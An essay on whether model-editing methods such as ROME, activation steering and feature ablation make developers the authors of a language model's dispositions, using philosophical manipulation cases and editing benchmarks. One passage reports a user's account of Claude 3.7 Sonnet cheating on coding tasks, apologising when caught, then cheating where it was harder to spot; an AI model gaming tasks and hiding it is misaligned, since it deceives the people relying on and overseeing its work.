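# Whether today's model editing gives developers enough control to be the authors of an AI's dispositions

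## How developers shape a model's behaviour, and why editing raises the question of authorship

Model editing techniques change how a trained language model behaves by altering the numbers inside it, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers have used them to correct outdated facts and to find out how models work. Developers can also use them to shape something closer to character, for example by making a model more cautious, less flattering, or more likely to admit when it does not know something. This last use raises the philosophical question of whether a person who edits a tendency into a model is the author of that tendency, roughly as a writer is the author of a sentence, or has only set off a change that happened to turn out well.

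### Weights, activations and training

A large language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, one fragment (a "token") at a time. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer combines information from different positions in the text, multiplies it by large tables of stored numbers called weights, and adds the result to the layer's input. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. The lists passed between layers are called activations, and the program computes new ones for every input. After the last layer, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

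Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts from random values and adjusts them with a procedure called gradient descent. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $L(\theta)$ for how badly the model predicts a batch of training text, then one step of training is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta).$$

For each weight, the gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ gives how much the error would grow if that weight rose slightly, and $\eta$ is a small step size. So each step nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the error. After many steps the model predicts text well, and developers move on to fine-tuning, which is further training on a new, smaller set of data, such as sample conversations. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which they supply a score (a "reward") for each answer. The procedure then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more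 likely.

Developers choose the data, the reward and the step size, but not the weights. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks in general learn their capabilities, so developers need to design only the training process.

One result is that a model has no entry for "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". It knows this fact in the sense that many different wordings of the question set off computations that all end at "Paris". *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, an essay on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, says, "A fact is not stored; it is enacted." Researchers still speak of stored associations, which is harmless as long as nobody takes it to mean that each fact has its own record.

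### Dispositions and single outputs

Suppose a developer wants a model to admit uncertainty when it has little evidence. A user asks whether two rarely prescribed drugs interact. The training text contained one small trial on the question, and the model answers that it is unsure.

The developer cannot conclude much from this one answer. The program picks tokens partly at random, so a second run might produce a confident "yes". The user's wording may have invited the hedge, or the model may hedge about everything. The developer wants a disposition, a standing tendency to respond in a certain way across a range of situations. In this case, the model should express doubt when its evidence is thin, whether the question is about the drugs, the birthplace of a minor poet or the contents of a file it has not opened, and answer plainly when the evidence is plentiful. A model that hedged at a constant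 rate, regardless of evidence, would have a different disposition.

### Three editing tools

Fact editing is a small, targeted change to a model's weights, meant to replace one stored association with another. For example, a developer might use it to make a model name a company's new chief executive instead of the old one.

Activation steering adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations while it runs, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. The developer in the example could record activations during hedged and confident answers, take the average difference between the two, and add it at one of the model's layers.

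Feature ablation removes one feature from a model's internal activity. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers have matched to something recognisable, such as flattery or legal language. If a developer suspected that a feature for sounding authoritative was making the model hedge less, they could use ablation to remove it.

ICLR Blogposts propose a classification of model changes in which facts and dispositions are far apart. It starts with rewrites of a single fact, for which precise weight-editing methods exist. Next come changes to a whole relation, such as every pairing of a country with its capital, and then changes to how a model organises its concepts. Changes to persona, reasoning style or "core behavioral tendencies" are at the far end, where the examples come from instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and safety training. The classification is conceptual and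 not based on experiments, but it matches practice in that developers have relied more on training the more an intended change resembles a disposition.

### Choosing a process and specifying a product

A person is a disposition's author when its content is that person's doing, and not merely an effect of something they did. A driver who splashes a pedestrian causes the pattern of mud on the coat but is not its author in any interesting sense.

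Suppose two developers both want a model to admit uncertainty. The first fine-tunes it on ten thousand conversations in which an assistant hedges whenever its sources run out. The second finds a direction in the model's activations that tracks expressed doubt and builds a change around it. The first developer has chosen a training process and must test the model to discover what disposition that process produced. Editing matters to the question of authorship because the second developer seems to have specified the disposition directly.

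Goodfire, a company that builds the tools, states the contrast most confidently. It works on interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do, and its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes ordinary training as an "astronomically expensive lottery ticket". Developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up, train again, and hope that their evaluations catch everything they care about. They cannot steer the training while it runs.

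Goodfire illustrates the problem with a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at maths but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into features people can label, to break down the weight update from one of these texts. Besides maths and pirate talk, the update strengthened features for "encouraging and positive language" and for transitional phrases that begin with "So", neither of which anyone had asked for. The developer who fine-tunes a model to admit uncertainty runs the same risk. If the training conversations that express uncertainty also happen to be long and apologetic, the model may well learn to give long, apologetic answers too.

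Under what Goodfire calls intentional design, a developer would see these components and choose among them. If a user complained about the pirate talk, the system would find the matching parts of the update by their labels and drop them. At present, a developer can either accept any learned program that gives the right outputs or write the program by hand, and Goodfire wants to work in the wide range between the two. It compares the change to the step from selective breeding to genetic engineering.

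Goodfire has an obvious interest in this forecast, though it is fairly candid in the essay about how far off it is. Current techniques shape "relatively simple behaviors", and specifying arbitrary complex ones is a long-term goal. The obvious method of removing the pirate talk, deleting its direction from each update, fails because the model learns the same thing another way. Goodfire maintains that other algorithms do work, and concedes that cleaner data would also solve such a simple case. The company is more optimistic about broad character traits, and lists caution among those that are relatively easy to detect and shape with today's tools. Caution is closely related to admitting uncertainty, but increasing it across the board would produce the constant hedging that the developer in the example was trying to avoid.

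The comparison with genetics also implies a limit on editors' control that Goodfire may not intend. A genetic engineer specifies a stretch of DNA, and the organism then develops. Similarly, an editor specifies a change to weights or activations, and the disposition is whatever the altered model goes on to do across thousands of situations. The editor certainly specifies that change more exactly than a trainer could. Whether the editor also specifies the disposition depends on how much control the change gives over it, which depends on the edit's reach, selectivity and persistence, and on the editor's foresight.

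### A repair by another model

A result from November 2026 looks at first like what Goodfire hopes for. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at maths without gradient-based training. Astra inspected the weights, identified a fault that made the model's reasoning loop, and changed 0.016% of the weights. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%, according to Franzen (2026) in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, and accuracy on a test of instruction-following rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, although the request was only about maths.

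The sixfold gain makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites a re-run in which the unedited model scored 44–52% with its long-form "thinking" mode off, as it is by default. So the edit mostly restored an ability that the loops had blocked. On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the maths score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

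How Astra arrived at the edit matters more for authorship than the edit's size. Franzen reports that the strongest attempt took 158 conversational turns, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, with an allowance of 50 evaluation requests that could each contain hundreds of examples. The researchers asked for better maths. Astra searched for changes that would achieve this, tested candidates, and settled on a fix for repetition, which the request had not mentioned. The researchers' role looks much like choosing a process, even though the result was an edit. The distinction between process and product therefore does not simply match the one between training and editing, since a person can edit a model and still leave the content of the change to a search.

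### How much control developers have now

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, is much more pessimistic. Its *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* starts from a premise Goodfire shares, that automated processes "grow" modern AI systems and nobody designs them. MIRI concludes that developers can at best proceed by trial and error and patch local problems, with little insight into their causes.

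Its main example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The company instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, and Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and make a series of antisemitic remarks. Musk said he had tinkered with the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, without success, and he blamed the underlying model. Eventually xAI had to instruct Grok not to look up what Musk, the company or Grok itself had said on controversial topics.

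The episode shows how much a result can differ from what was instructed. It is weaker evidence about editing, because the remedies in MIRI's account are all instructions, and the memo does not discuss fact editing, steering or ablation. Another case in the memo, in which a model's disposition persisted after it apologised, is closer to the developer's problem. A user reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, cheated on coding tasks, apologised when caught, and then went back to cheating in places that were harder to spot.

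Developers might edit a model's behaviour more successfully if they first understood the mechanism behind it. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued the most ambitious form of this understanding, a full account of a model's mechanisms in terms of parts and their interactions. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that this has proven difficult, and that over the past year the team has turned toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey also attributes the change to urgent demand, since newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and somebody has to monitor them. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in Nanda, Engels and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

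A developer may not need a full account of how the model works to change one disposition, but they do have to know which parts of the network produce it and what else depends on those parts. Those dependencies could be anywhere in the rest of the model, so even a modest edit can require knowledge that nobody yet has.

Some researchers think this knowledge is nearer than it looks. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Many in the field had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Their best-known example was a neuron in an early image-recognition model that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this seemingly arbitrary packing is mostly a kind of generalisation, and that the cat-and-car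 neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. The essay had a mixed reception. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Even with a correct label for every neuron, the developer would still have to work out how thousands of them combine to produce a hedge about one drug and a plain answer about another.

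## The control that authorship of a disposition requires

A developer can be connected to a model's disposition in several ways without being its author. The simplest is by causing it. Suppose a contractor assembling training data leaves in several thousand drug leaflets by mistake, and the model learns from them to tell people to ask a doctor. The contractor caused the model's caution about medicines but never had it in mind, so the caution would be an accident even if it turned out to be useful.

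Owning a system means having rights over it. A hospital that buys a model outright may copy, modify or delete it. If the model already tended to express uncertainty when the hospital bought it, the hospital owns a system with that disposition but contributed nothing to the disposition.

People can also be answerable for harm a disposition leads to. A pharmacy chain that puts a model on its website may have to compensate a customer who relied on a confident but false answer about two drugs. The chain may not know why the model is overconfident, but it would have to pay because it put the model in front of customers, much as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite.

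Someone can be a disposition's author without owning the system or answering for the harm it does. This is easy to miss because the company that causes a disposition often does both. An engineer on a short contract who specified exactly when a model should hedge, and got exactly that, would be that disposition's author if anyone would, even after leaving with no rights in the model and no liability for it.

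An engineer authors a disposition only if its content, the pattern of responses across situations, is the engineer's own doing. So the engineer must have had that pattern in mind, at least roughly, and the model must have the pattern because the engineer had it in mind. The question about control is how strong that connection must be.

### Diana and Ernie

The philosopher Alfred Mele devised a case in which one agent has complete control over what another will do. Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out from the laws and the state of the universe that a zygote with a particular arrangement of atoms, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about, so she makes the zygote. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, is sane, self-controlled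 and good at reasoning. He considers his options, judges that a certain action is best, and performs it. In Torek's *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, the action is stealing a wallet. Mele adds that Diana also planned everything else Ernie does.

Mele uses the case in an argument about free will. Its premises are that Ernie is not free or responsible, and that he does not differ relevantly from people conceived in the ordinary way in a deterministic universe. If both are true, nobody in such a universe is free or responsible.

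Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, points out how much Diana has to control. A zygote has very few properties compared with everything a person meets in thirty years, so she cannot put just any zygote into just any surroundings. She has to fit Ernie and his circumstances to each other at every step. Torek adds that small physical differences can grow into large ones, so she would need to know the microscopic state of everything within thirty light years.

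Diana needs only one course of events to go as planned, and she knows in advance what it will be. A developer lacks this advantage even in principle, because users choose the questions and the developer needs a disposition that persists whatever they ask.

### Manipulated people and their manipulators

Philosophers have mostly used Diana's case to ask about Ernie. In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) sort philosophers' explanations of why manipulated people seem not to be responsible into two families. They begin with another pair of Mele's characters, Chuck and Sally. Chuck deliberately made himself cruel, and kills people. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists replaces her values with Chuck's while she sleeps. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, finds that the wish fits her values, and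 kills him. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his killing but Sally is not responsible for hers.

According to bypassing views, the difference lies in how Sally acquired her values. The psychologists bypassed her capacities to assess values critically and decide which to keep. Bypassing doesn't require a psychologist, so if a freak electromagnetic storm had changed a woman called Natalie in the same way, defenders of these views could excuse her on the same grounds. Ernie's case is harder for them because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass.

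According to manipulator-focused views, manipulated people are less responsible because they are subject to another agent's will. This explains why Ernie and Sally both seem less than fully responsible, but it gives no reason to excuse Natalie, because nobody manipulated her. De Marco and Cyr think every existing view has some implausible result, and that the cases which favour bypassing views are more varied than people usually suppose.

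Neither family of views settles who authored the outcome. Nobody caused the storm, so Natalie's new character has no author, even if she is not responsible for what she does. De Marco and Cyr also imagine psychologists who want Sally to bake a neighbour a pie but mistakenly turn her into a murderer. De Marco and Cyr expect anyone who excused Sally in the original case to excuse her here too. But the psychologists hardly authored the murder, since they meant her to bake a pie.

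Responsibility does not have to pass to the manipulator when the manipulated person lacks it, and De Marco and Cyr deny that manipulator-focused views require this. Their survey of the debate, *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024), reports a worry that people first blame the manipulator and then wrongly infer that the victim is innocent. One reply is to stipulate that Diana, the manipulator, is "stark raving mad" and so not responsible either. She would still have planned the theft in every detail, so she could be its author without being to blame for it.

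Buckareff goes further in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, arguing that what a directly manipulated person does is not an exercise of that person's intentional agency. Even if this is right, it does not settle whose doing the behavior is.

Inferring Diana's authorship from Ernie's lack of responsibility therefore requires a further premise, that when a manipulator has enough control over what someone does, the content of what they do is the manipulator's doing. This is plausible for Diana, because Ernie does exactly what she planned and does it because she planned it. It is also the premise that matters for language models, since a developer might be the author of a model's disposition whether or not the model can be responsible for anything. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, quotes a defence of Mele's argument that compares Diana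 to designers of robots, who "program the responses of their machines to various stimuli". That comparison assumes that the designers have control, but nobody can assume that developers have such control over language models.

The philosopher Gideon Yaffe's version of the manipulator-focused view is especially relevant to developers because it concerns patterns of response, not just single acts. As De Marco and Cyr explain it, Yaffe's manipulator tracks the pattern, which means the manipulator would intervene to restore it if the person began to stray. Suppose Sally, after killing George, also kills a neighbour who saw her dispose of the body. The psychologists neither intended nor foresaw this second killing, but De Marco and Cyr allow that the psychologists may have tracked the pattern it belongs to. By the same reasoning, the author of a disposition to admit uncertainty need not foresee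 a question about the birthplace of a minor poet, provided the model's doubt about it belongs to the pattern the author had in mind.

### Control as repeatable success

Diana has complete control, and no developer has anything like it, so a useful standard has to allow for degrees. In *The contours of control*, Shepherd (2013) bases such a standard on how often an agent would succeed if circumstances varied. An agent succeeds to the extent that its behaviour matches its plan. A single success may be luck, as when Shepherd's batter Frankie hits a home run with his eyes shut.

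Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, refines the definition. Let $P$ be the plan, $C$ a set of circumstances, and $L$ a level of match between behaviour and plan. The agent's degree of control is then a success rate:

$$\text{control} = \frac{\text{circumstances in } C \text{ where behaviour matches } P \text{ to level } L \text{ or better}}{\text{all circumstances in } C}$$

The plan must play a causal role in the behaviour in each of these circumstances, and the set of circumstances must be well selected. In Shepherd's example, Bill aims for the bullseye in 100 circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times, and lands within five inches 82 times. His control is therefore 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how closely the throw must match his plan.

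A set of circumstances is well selected only if it is large enough that adding more would make no real difference to the result, and whoever selects it has to state what varies and what stays fixed. An amateur darts player who throws well in his own pub with his own darts may do much worse elsewhere, while a professional does well almost anywhere. Similarly, a developer who tests an edit only on questions like those used to design it has measured only how well the edit works in familiar circumstances.

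Shepherd treats an agent's control as a collection of success rates, because a single average over all circumstances would hide why the agent does well in some and badly in others. Shepherd treats dispositions similarly, discussing a proposal that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of cases. Shepherd suggests counting only the cases that matter for the system in question. Under this proposal, a model can have the disposition to admit uncertainty even if it sometimes bluffs.

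Shepherd writes about an agent's control over their own behaviour, and a model's answers are not the developer's behaviour. Extending the account to them seems fair, since a dart has also left the thrower's hand by the time it lands. But it means that both the questions users ask the edited model and the occasions on which the developer makes such an edit can vary.

Shepherd's account also limits an agent's control to events that the agent's plan represents as helping to carry it out. By that test, the researchers who asked GPT-6 Astra for better maths did not control its fix for repetition.

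### The strongest cause

Shepherd's measure does not compare the agent with other influences on the outcome. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias make that comparison central. They start from an interventionist theory of causation, on which $X$ causes $Y$ if, in at least some conditions, an intervention that changed $X$ would reliably change $Y$. In the definition that De Marco and Cyr quote, the causal source of an outcome is whichever prior cause has the strongest invariant relation to it. The relation between $X$ and $Y$ is stronger than the relation between $W$ and $Y$ if it meets two conditions:

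1. With background conditions held fixed, it predicts $Y$ under a wider range of interventions on $X$ than the other relation does under interventions on $W$.
2. It predicts $Y$ across a wider range of changes to the background conditions.

Torek calls what the first condition requires "reliability" and what the second requires "stability". A world-class darts player's decisions are reliable causes, because a decision to aim elsewhere would send the dart elsewhere. De Marco and Cyr illustrate stability with two shootings far from medical help. A shot to the heart is a more stable cause of death than a shot to the leg, because fewer changes in the surroundings would save the victim.

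Deery and Nahmias use stability to distinguish Diana's causal role in the theft from Ernie's. If Ernie heard, just before stealing the wallet, that his sister had landed on Mars, he could be so proud that he forgot about the theft. He could not have planned for this news when he decided to steal. Diana would have foreseen it and made his zygote differently, so that he still stole the wallet. Her decision therefore predicts the theft across more conditions than his does, which on their account makes her its causal source.

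The developer's decision is one cause of the model's behaviour among several, including the original training text, later fine-tuning, the system prompt and the wording of each question. The developer's control is reliable if a different decision would have produced a correspondingly different disposition. For example, a developer with reliable control who had wanted the model to express doubt about medicine but not about law could have got that instead. Control is stable if the developer's decision still determines how the model behaves when the other causes change.

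A different agent may best satisfy each of the two conditions. De Marco and Cyr describe a mob boss who orders a hitman to kill someone. The boss's decision is more stably related to the murder, but the hitman's decisions about how and when to do it are more reliably related to its details. Neither relation is stronger overall, so the definition picks out no source. Torek objects to the idea that there must be a single source, because several people acting together toward a goal can each be responsible for the result.

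For judging authorship, how reliable and stable a developer's control over a disposition is matters more than whether the developer has the most control. When many weak influences shape a disposition, even the strongest may be weak. A developer could also have a great deal of control even if whoever writes the system prompt has slightly more.

### Four measures

These accounts together suggest four measures of an edit, each of which can be expressed as a proportion. Suppose a developer prepares 1,000 questions, and the model has thin evidence on 500 of them and plentiful evidence on the rest. Before the edit, it hedges on 100 of the thin-evidence questions and answers all the others confidently. The intended disposition requires a change on 400 questions and no change on 600. The results in the table are invented.

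| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Of the responses that ought to change, the share that change as intended | 300 of 400 (75%) |
| Selectivity | Of the responses that ought to stay the same, the share that do | 540 of 600 (90%) |
| Persistence | Of the responses that the edit changed as intended, the share that stay that way after a later change to the model | 240 of 300 (80%) |
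| Foresight | Of the editor's predictions about the edited model's responses, the share that come true | 880 of 1,000 (88%) |

Reach is Shepherd's idea of success across varied circumstances, applied to the change the developer wants. Reach covers the change's implications as well as its most obvious instances. For example, a model that says it does not know whether two drugs interact should not then recommend taking them together.

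Selectivity matters because a disposition includes when *not* to respond in a certain way. An edit that made the model hedge on everything would have a reach of 100% but a selectivity of about 17%, because it would leave alone only the 100 responses that already hedged. A fair test would also cover things unrelated to uncertainty, such as arithmetic and tone, since an edit can change those too.

Persistence measures one part of stability. A persistence score means little unless the developer reports how the model was changed after the edit, because a day of fine-tuning on new drug data is a milder test than months of training on broad data.

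The foresight condition is based on Diana, who works out how the zygote will turn out before she makes it. Foresight is also connected with reliability, because a developer who wants to be able to choose among several dispositions has to know which edit would produce each one. The 88% in the table is only slightly better than the 84% (840 out of 1,000) that a developer would have scored by predicting that the edit would work on every question. Foresight is useful mainly when it lets the developer predict which questions the edit will fail on.

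Of the four, foresight has the weakest claim to be part of control itself. Shepherd's success rate does not measure it, and in *The Shape of Agency* Shepherd argues that skill often depends on knowledge but does not require it. In *Intentional action and knowledge-centred theories of control*, Carter and Shepherd examine the rival idea that control rules out accident because it requires knowledge, either of facts or of how to do something. The case for requiring foresight is stronger for authorship. Someone who tries edits at random and keeps whichever one scores best may achieve high reach and selectivity with little idea beforehand of what disposition would result.

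### The central argument

The argument against authorship by editing is short:

1. A developer authors a disposition by editing only if the edit gives the developer enough reach, selectivity, persistence and foresight.
2. Current edits do not give developers enough of all four.
3. So current editing does not make developers the authors of a model's dispositions.

The conclusion follows from the premises and applies only to editing. It leaves open whether developers can become authors another way, such as through training, and it does not release them from responsibility for harm.

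Premise (1) requires enough of each measure because a high score on one cannot make up for a very low score on another. The model that hedges on everything shows this for reach and selectivity. The requirement is more open to doubt for persistence, since a sculptor who carves a swan out of ice is its author even if it soon melts. But the swan is complete before it melts, whereas a disposition has to last for some time to exist at all. Developers often continue training models they have edited, and if a routine update removed the model's willingness to admit uncertainty, the developer would have produced some hedged answers but not much of a disposition.

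Whether the argument succeeds depends largely on the word "enough".

Suppose "control" means *complete* control, so that an author needs 100% on every measure. Premise (2) is then almost certainly true, since a single stray answer would support it, but premise (1) becomes very hard to believe. Kearns describes a version of Mele's case in which there is a small chance every few seconds that Ernie will become incapacitated. He never does, and he carries out Diana's whole plan. It would be odd to say that his life is no longer her design just because he might have been incapacitated.

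Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, argue that determinism does not make perfect prediction possible in any world with laws of nature like ours. According to De Marco and Cyr, Deery and Nahmias also hold that a manipulator in a deterministic world could not form the relevant kind of effective intention without perfect prediction. De Marco and Cyr reply that people regularly form and carry out long-term intentions without predicting perfectly, and that one person can control another without foreseeing everything the other will do. Their reply seems right. A standard of complete control would also rule out nearly everything people ordinarily count as authorship, such as writing a recipe that turns out slightly differently in every kitchen.

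"Enough" could instead mean *above a threshold* on each measure. Shepherd's account of intentional action has this form, since it requires a sufficient degree of control and a good plan. Premise (1) is much more plausible on this reading, and premise (2) becomes a claim that experiments can support or undermine. But it is hard to say where the threshold should be. The invented edit in the table would pass if the threshold were 70% on every measure, but at 80% it would fail on reach. No argument about Diana or Bill's darts settles which figure is right, and the answer may well vary with the disposition. A model that bluffs on about a quarter of the drug questions it should hedge on is much further from what its developer intended than one that is occasionally not cheerful. Still, an edit that reached only a tenth of the relevant questions would fail at any reasonable threshold, so an exact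 figure is unnecessary if current edits fall far enough short.

Finally, "enough" could mean "in proportion", so that more control brings more authorship. Influence does come in degrees, and it can be as slight as that of Mele's manipulator, who only gives a man a few extra urges to snack. On this reading, there is no threshold for current edits to miss, so the argument would have to conclude instead that developers author the dispositions they edit only to the extent that their edits give them control.

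That extent is hard to express as a single number. For the model that hedges on everything, averaging reach and selectivity gives about 58%, which wrongly suggests the model is more than halfway to admitting uncertainty when the evidence is thin. Taking the lower of the two gives 17%, which is closer to the truth but ignores everything the edit did well. Shepherd's reason for keeping success rates separate also applies here, and a developer's share of authorship is easier to judge from the four figures side by side.

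## Fact editing and the consequences that do not follow

The four measures are easiest to apply to facts, because a question about a fact usually has one right answer and logic often settles what else has to change with it. Suppose a developer edits a model to name a company's new chief executive. If a user then asks where the company's chief executive went to university, the model should give the new one's university. Editing methods can often change the name, but getting the model to change its answer about the university is much harder, largely because of how the edits work.

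### How ROME rewrites an association

The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) began by looking for where a model recalls a fact. Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run uses an ordinary prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, completes with "Seattle". The second run adds random noise to the tokens of the tower's name, which usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". The third run keeps the noise but restores one activation from the first run, to measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

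Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect ran through the layers' feedforward parts, which process each token on its own.

A feedforward part ends by multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, $W$. ROME treats this matrix as a key-value store. The input is a key, $k$, which represents the subject, and the output, $Wk$, is a value, which carries the information the model retrieves about that subject. The same matrix maps every subject's key to its value.

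To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It finds the key. It runs the model on a set of short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages what enters $W$ at the last token of the name. This average is $k_*$.
2. It finds the value. It searches for an output, $v_*$, that would make the model answer "Paris" if $W$ produced it, and that would disturb the model's account of what kind of thing the Space Needle is as little as possible. No weight has changed yet.
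3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ now yields $v_*$.

The third step has an exact formula:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

The term $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the new value and the old one. The matrix $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the other keys in the store. The edited matrix changes the outputs for those other keys less, in total squared error, than any other matrix that maps $k_*$ to $v_*$.

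Early results were good. In tests on 7,500 invented facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. It still preferred the right answer for 75.4% of similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, compared with 78.1% before editing.

### A case in two dimensions

A store with only two dimensions shows what the formula does to everything else. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that every key simply returns itself, and let $C$ be the identity too. The Space Needle's key is $(1,0)$ and the new value, for Paris, is $(0,1)$. The gap is $(0,1)-(1,0)=(-1,1)$, the denominator is 1, and the update is

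$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, the Space Needle | $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| $(0.6,0.8)$, partly overlapping | $(0.6,0.8)$ | $(0,1.4)$ |
| $(0,1)$, no overlap | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ |

For any key $k$, the output changes by $(k_*\cdot k)\,\Lambda$. The second key has an overlap of 0.6 with the Space Needle's, so its value moves 0.6 times as far in the same direction.

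Suppose the second key belongs to another Seattle landmark, which appears in similar texts, and the third to an engineer who maintains the Space Needle's lifts. If the Space Needle were in Paris, the engineer would work in Paris and the other landmark would still be in Seattle. But the edit shifts the landmark towards Paris, because its key overlaps with the Space Needle's, and leaves the engineer in Seattle, because her key doesn't overlap and the formula has no term for what the new fact implies.

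A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room for keys that barely overlap, and $C$ protects the directions that many keys use. Later layers also work on the edited output, so some implied facts do change when the model must reach them through the Space Needle. But Meng and colleagues report the kind of failure that the small case predicts. After an edit to the Space Needle's location, a prompt asking for Seattle's iconic landmark needs a second edit, because its subject is the city.

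The other half of the pattern also holds in real models, where editing one fact changes the model's output for facts that overlap with it. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, measured how similar a model's activations for two facts were before any edit. They then edited one fact and recorded how much the model's output for the other changed. Over 1,000 pairs of facts, with three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between similarity and disturbance ranged from about 0.70 to 0.92. The two facts can be unrelated. In one illustration, an edit to a political fact changes an answer about music.

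This result lets a developer check beforehand which facts an edit puts at risk. The check predicts how much an output will move, but not what the model will then answer. The correlations may also make the method look slightly better than it is, since Baser and colleagues picked pairs that ranged from slight to severe disturbance, and a wide range makes a correlation easier to find.

### Testing what an edit implies

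A ripple effect is a change to a related fact that logically follows from an edit. Cohen, Biran and colleagues built RippleEdits, the first broad test of such effects, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). They illustrate its six kinds of question with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Kind of test | What should hold after the edit |
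|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe has Prince as a sibling |
| Composition through the new object | Carminowe's profession is among the professions of Prince's siblings |
| Composition through another subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
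| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

The first four rows test reach and the last two test selectivity. Cohen and colleagues made the test fairly generous by counting only successful edits and questions whose underlying facts the model had known before the edit. Even so, the methods that change weights averaged only 38–66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. They scored at least 86.8% on aliases in every setting, but their scores on logical generalisation varied much more. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for famous ones, perhaps because so many other facts depend on a famous subject.

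Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and started the prompt with a sentence such as "Imagine that Carminowe were Prince's sibling". On LLaMA, a Meta model, this beat ROME by 29 points. The model could evidently infer many of the implications when the prompt stated the new fact, so the fault lay with the edit.

In a sample of 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5%, as with the engineer in the two-dimensional case, whose workplace stayed the same. In 45% it gave no real answer, producing text like "unknown", and in 34.5% it gave a wrong or irrelevant one. Edits often remove a related fact without replacing it with the implied one. For a developer this is worse than no change, because the old answer is at least predictable.

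Editing methods had improved by 2026. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first measured five earlier methods on GPT-J. On average, these updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and broke 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Before each edit, the new method, JNO, uses logical rules to list which other facts must change and which must not. It then chooses new values for the edited fact and its listed consequences together, penalising large changes to any key that points in the same direction as a protected one. If the plan looks likely to fail, JNO does not make the edit, which happened for 3.7% of requests.

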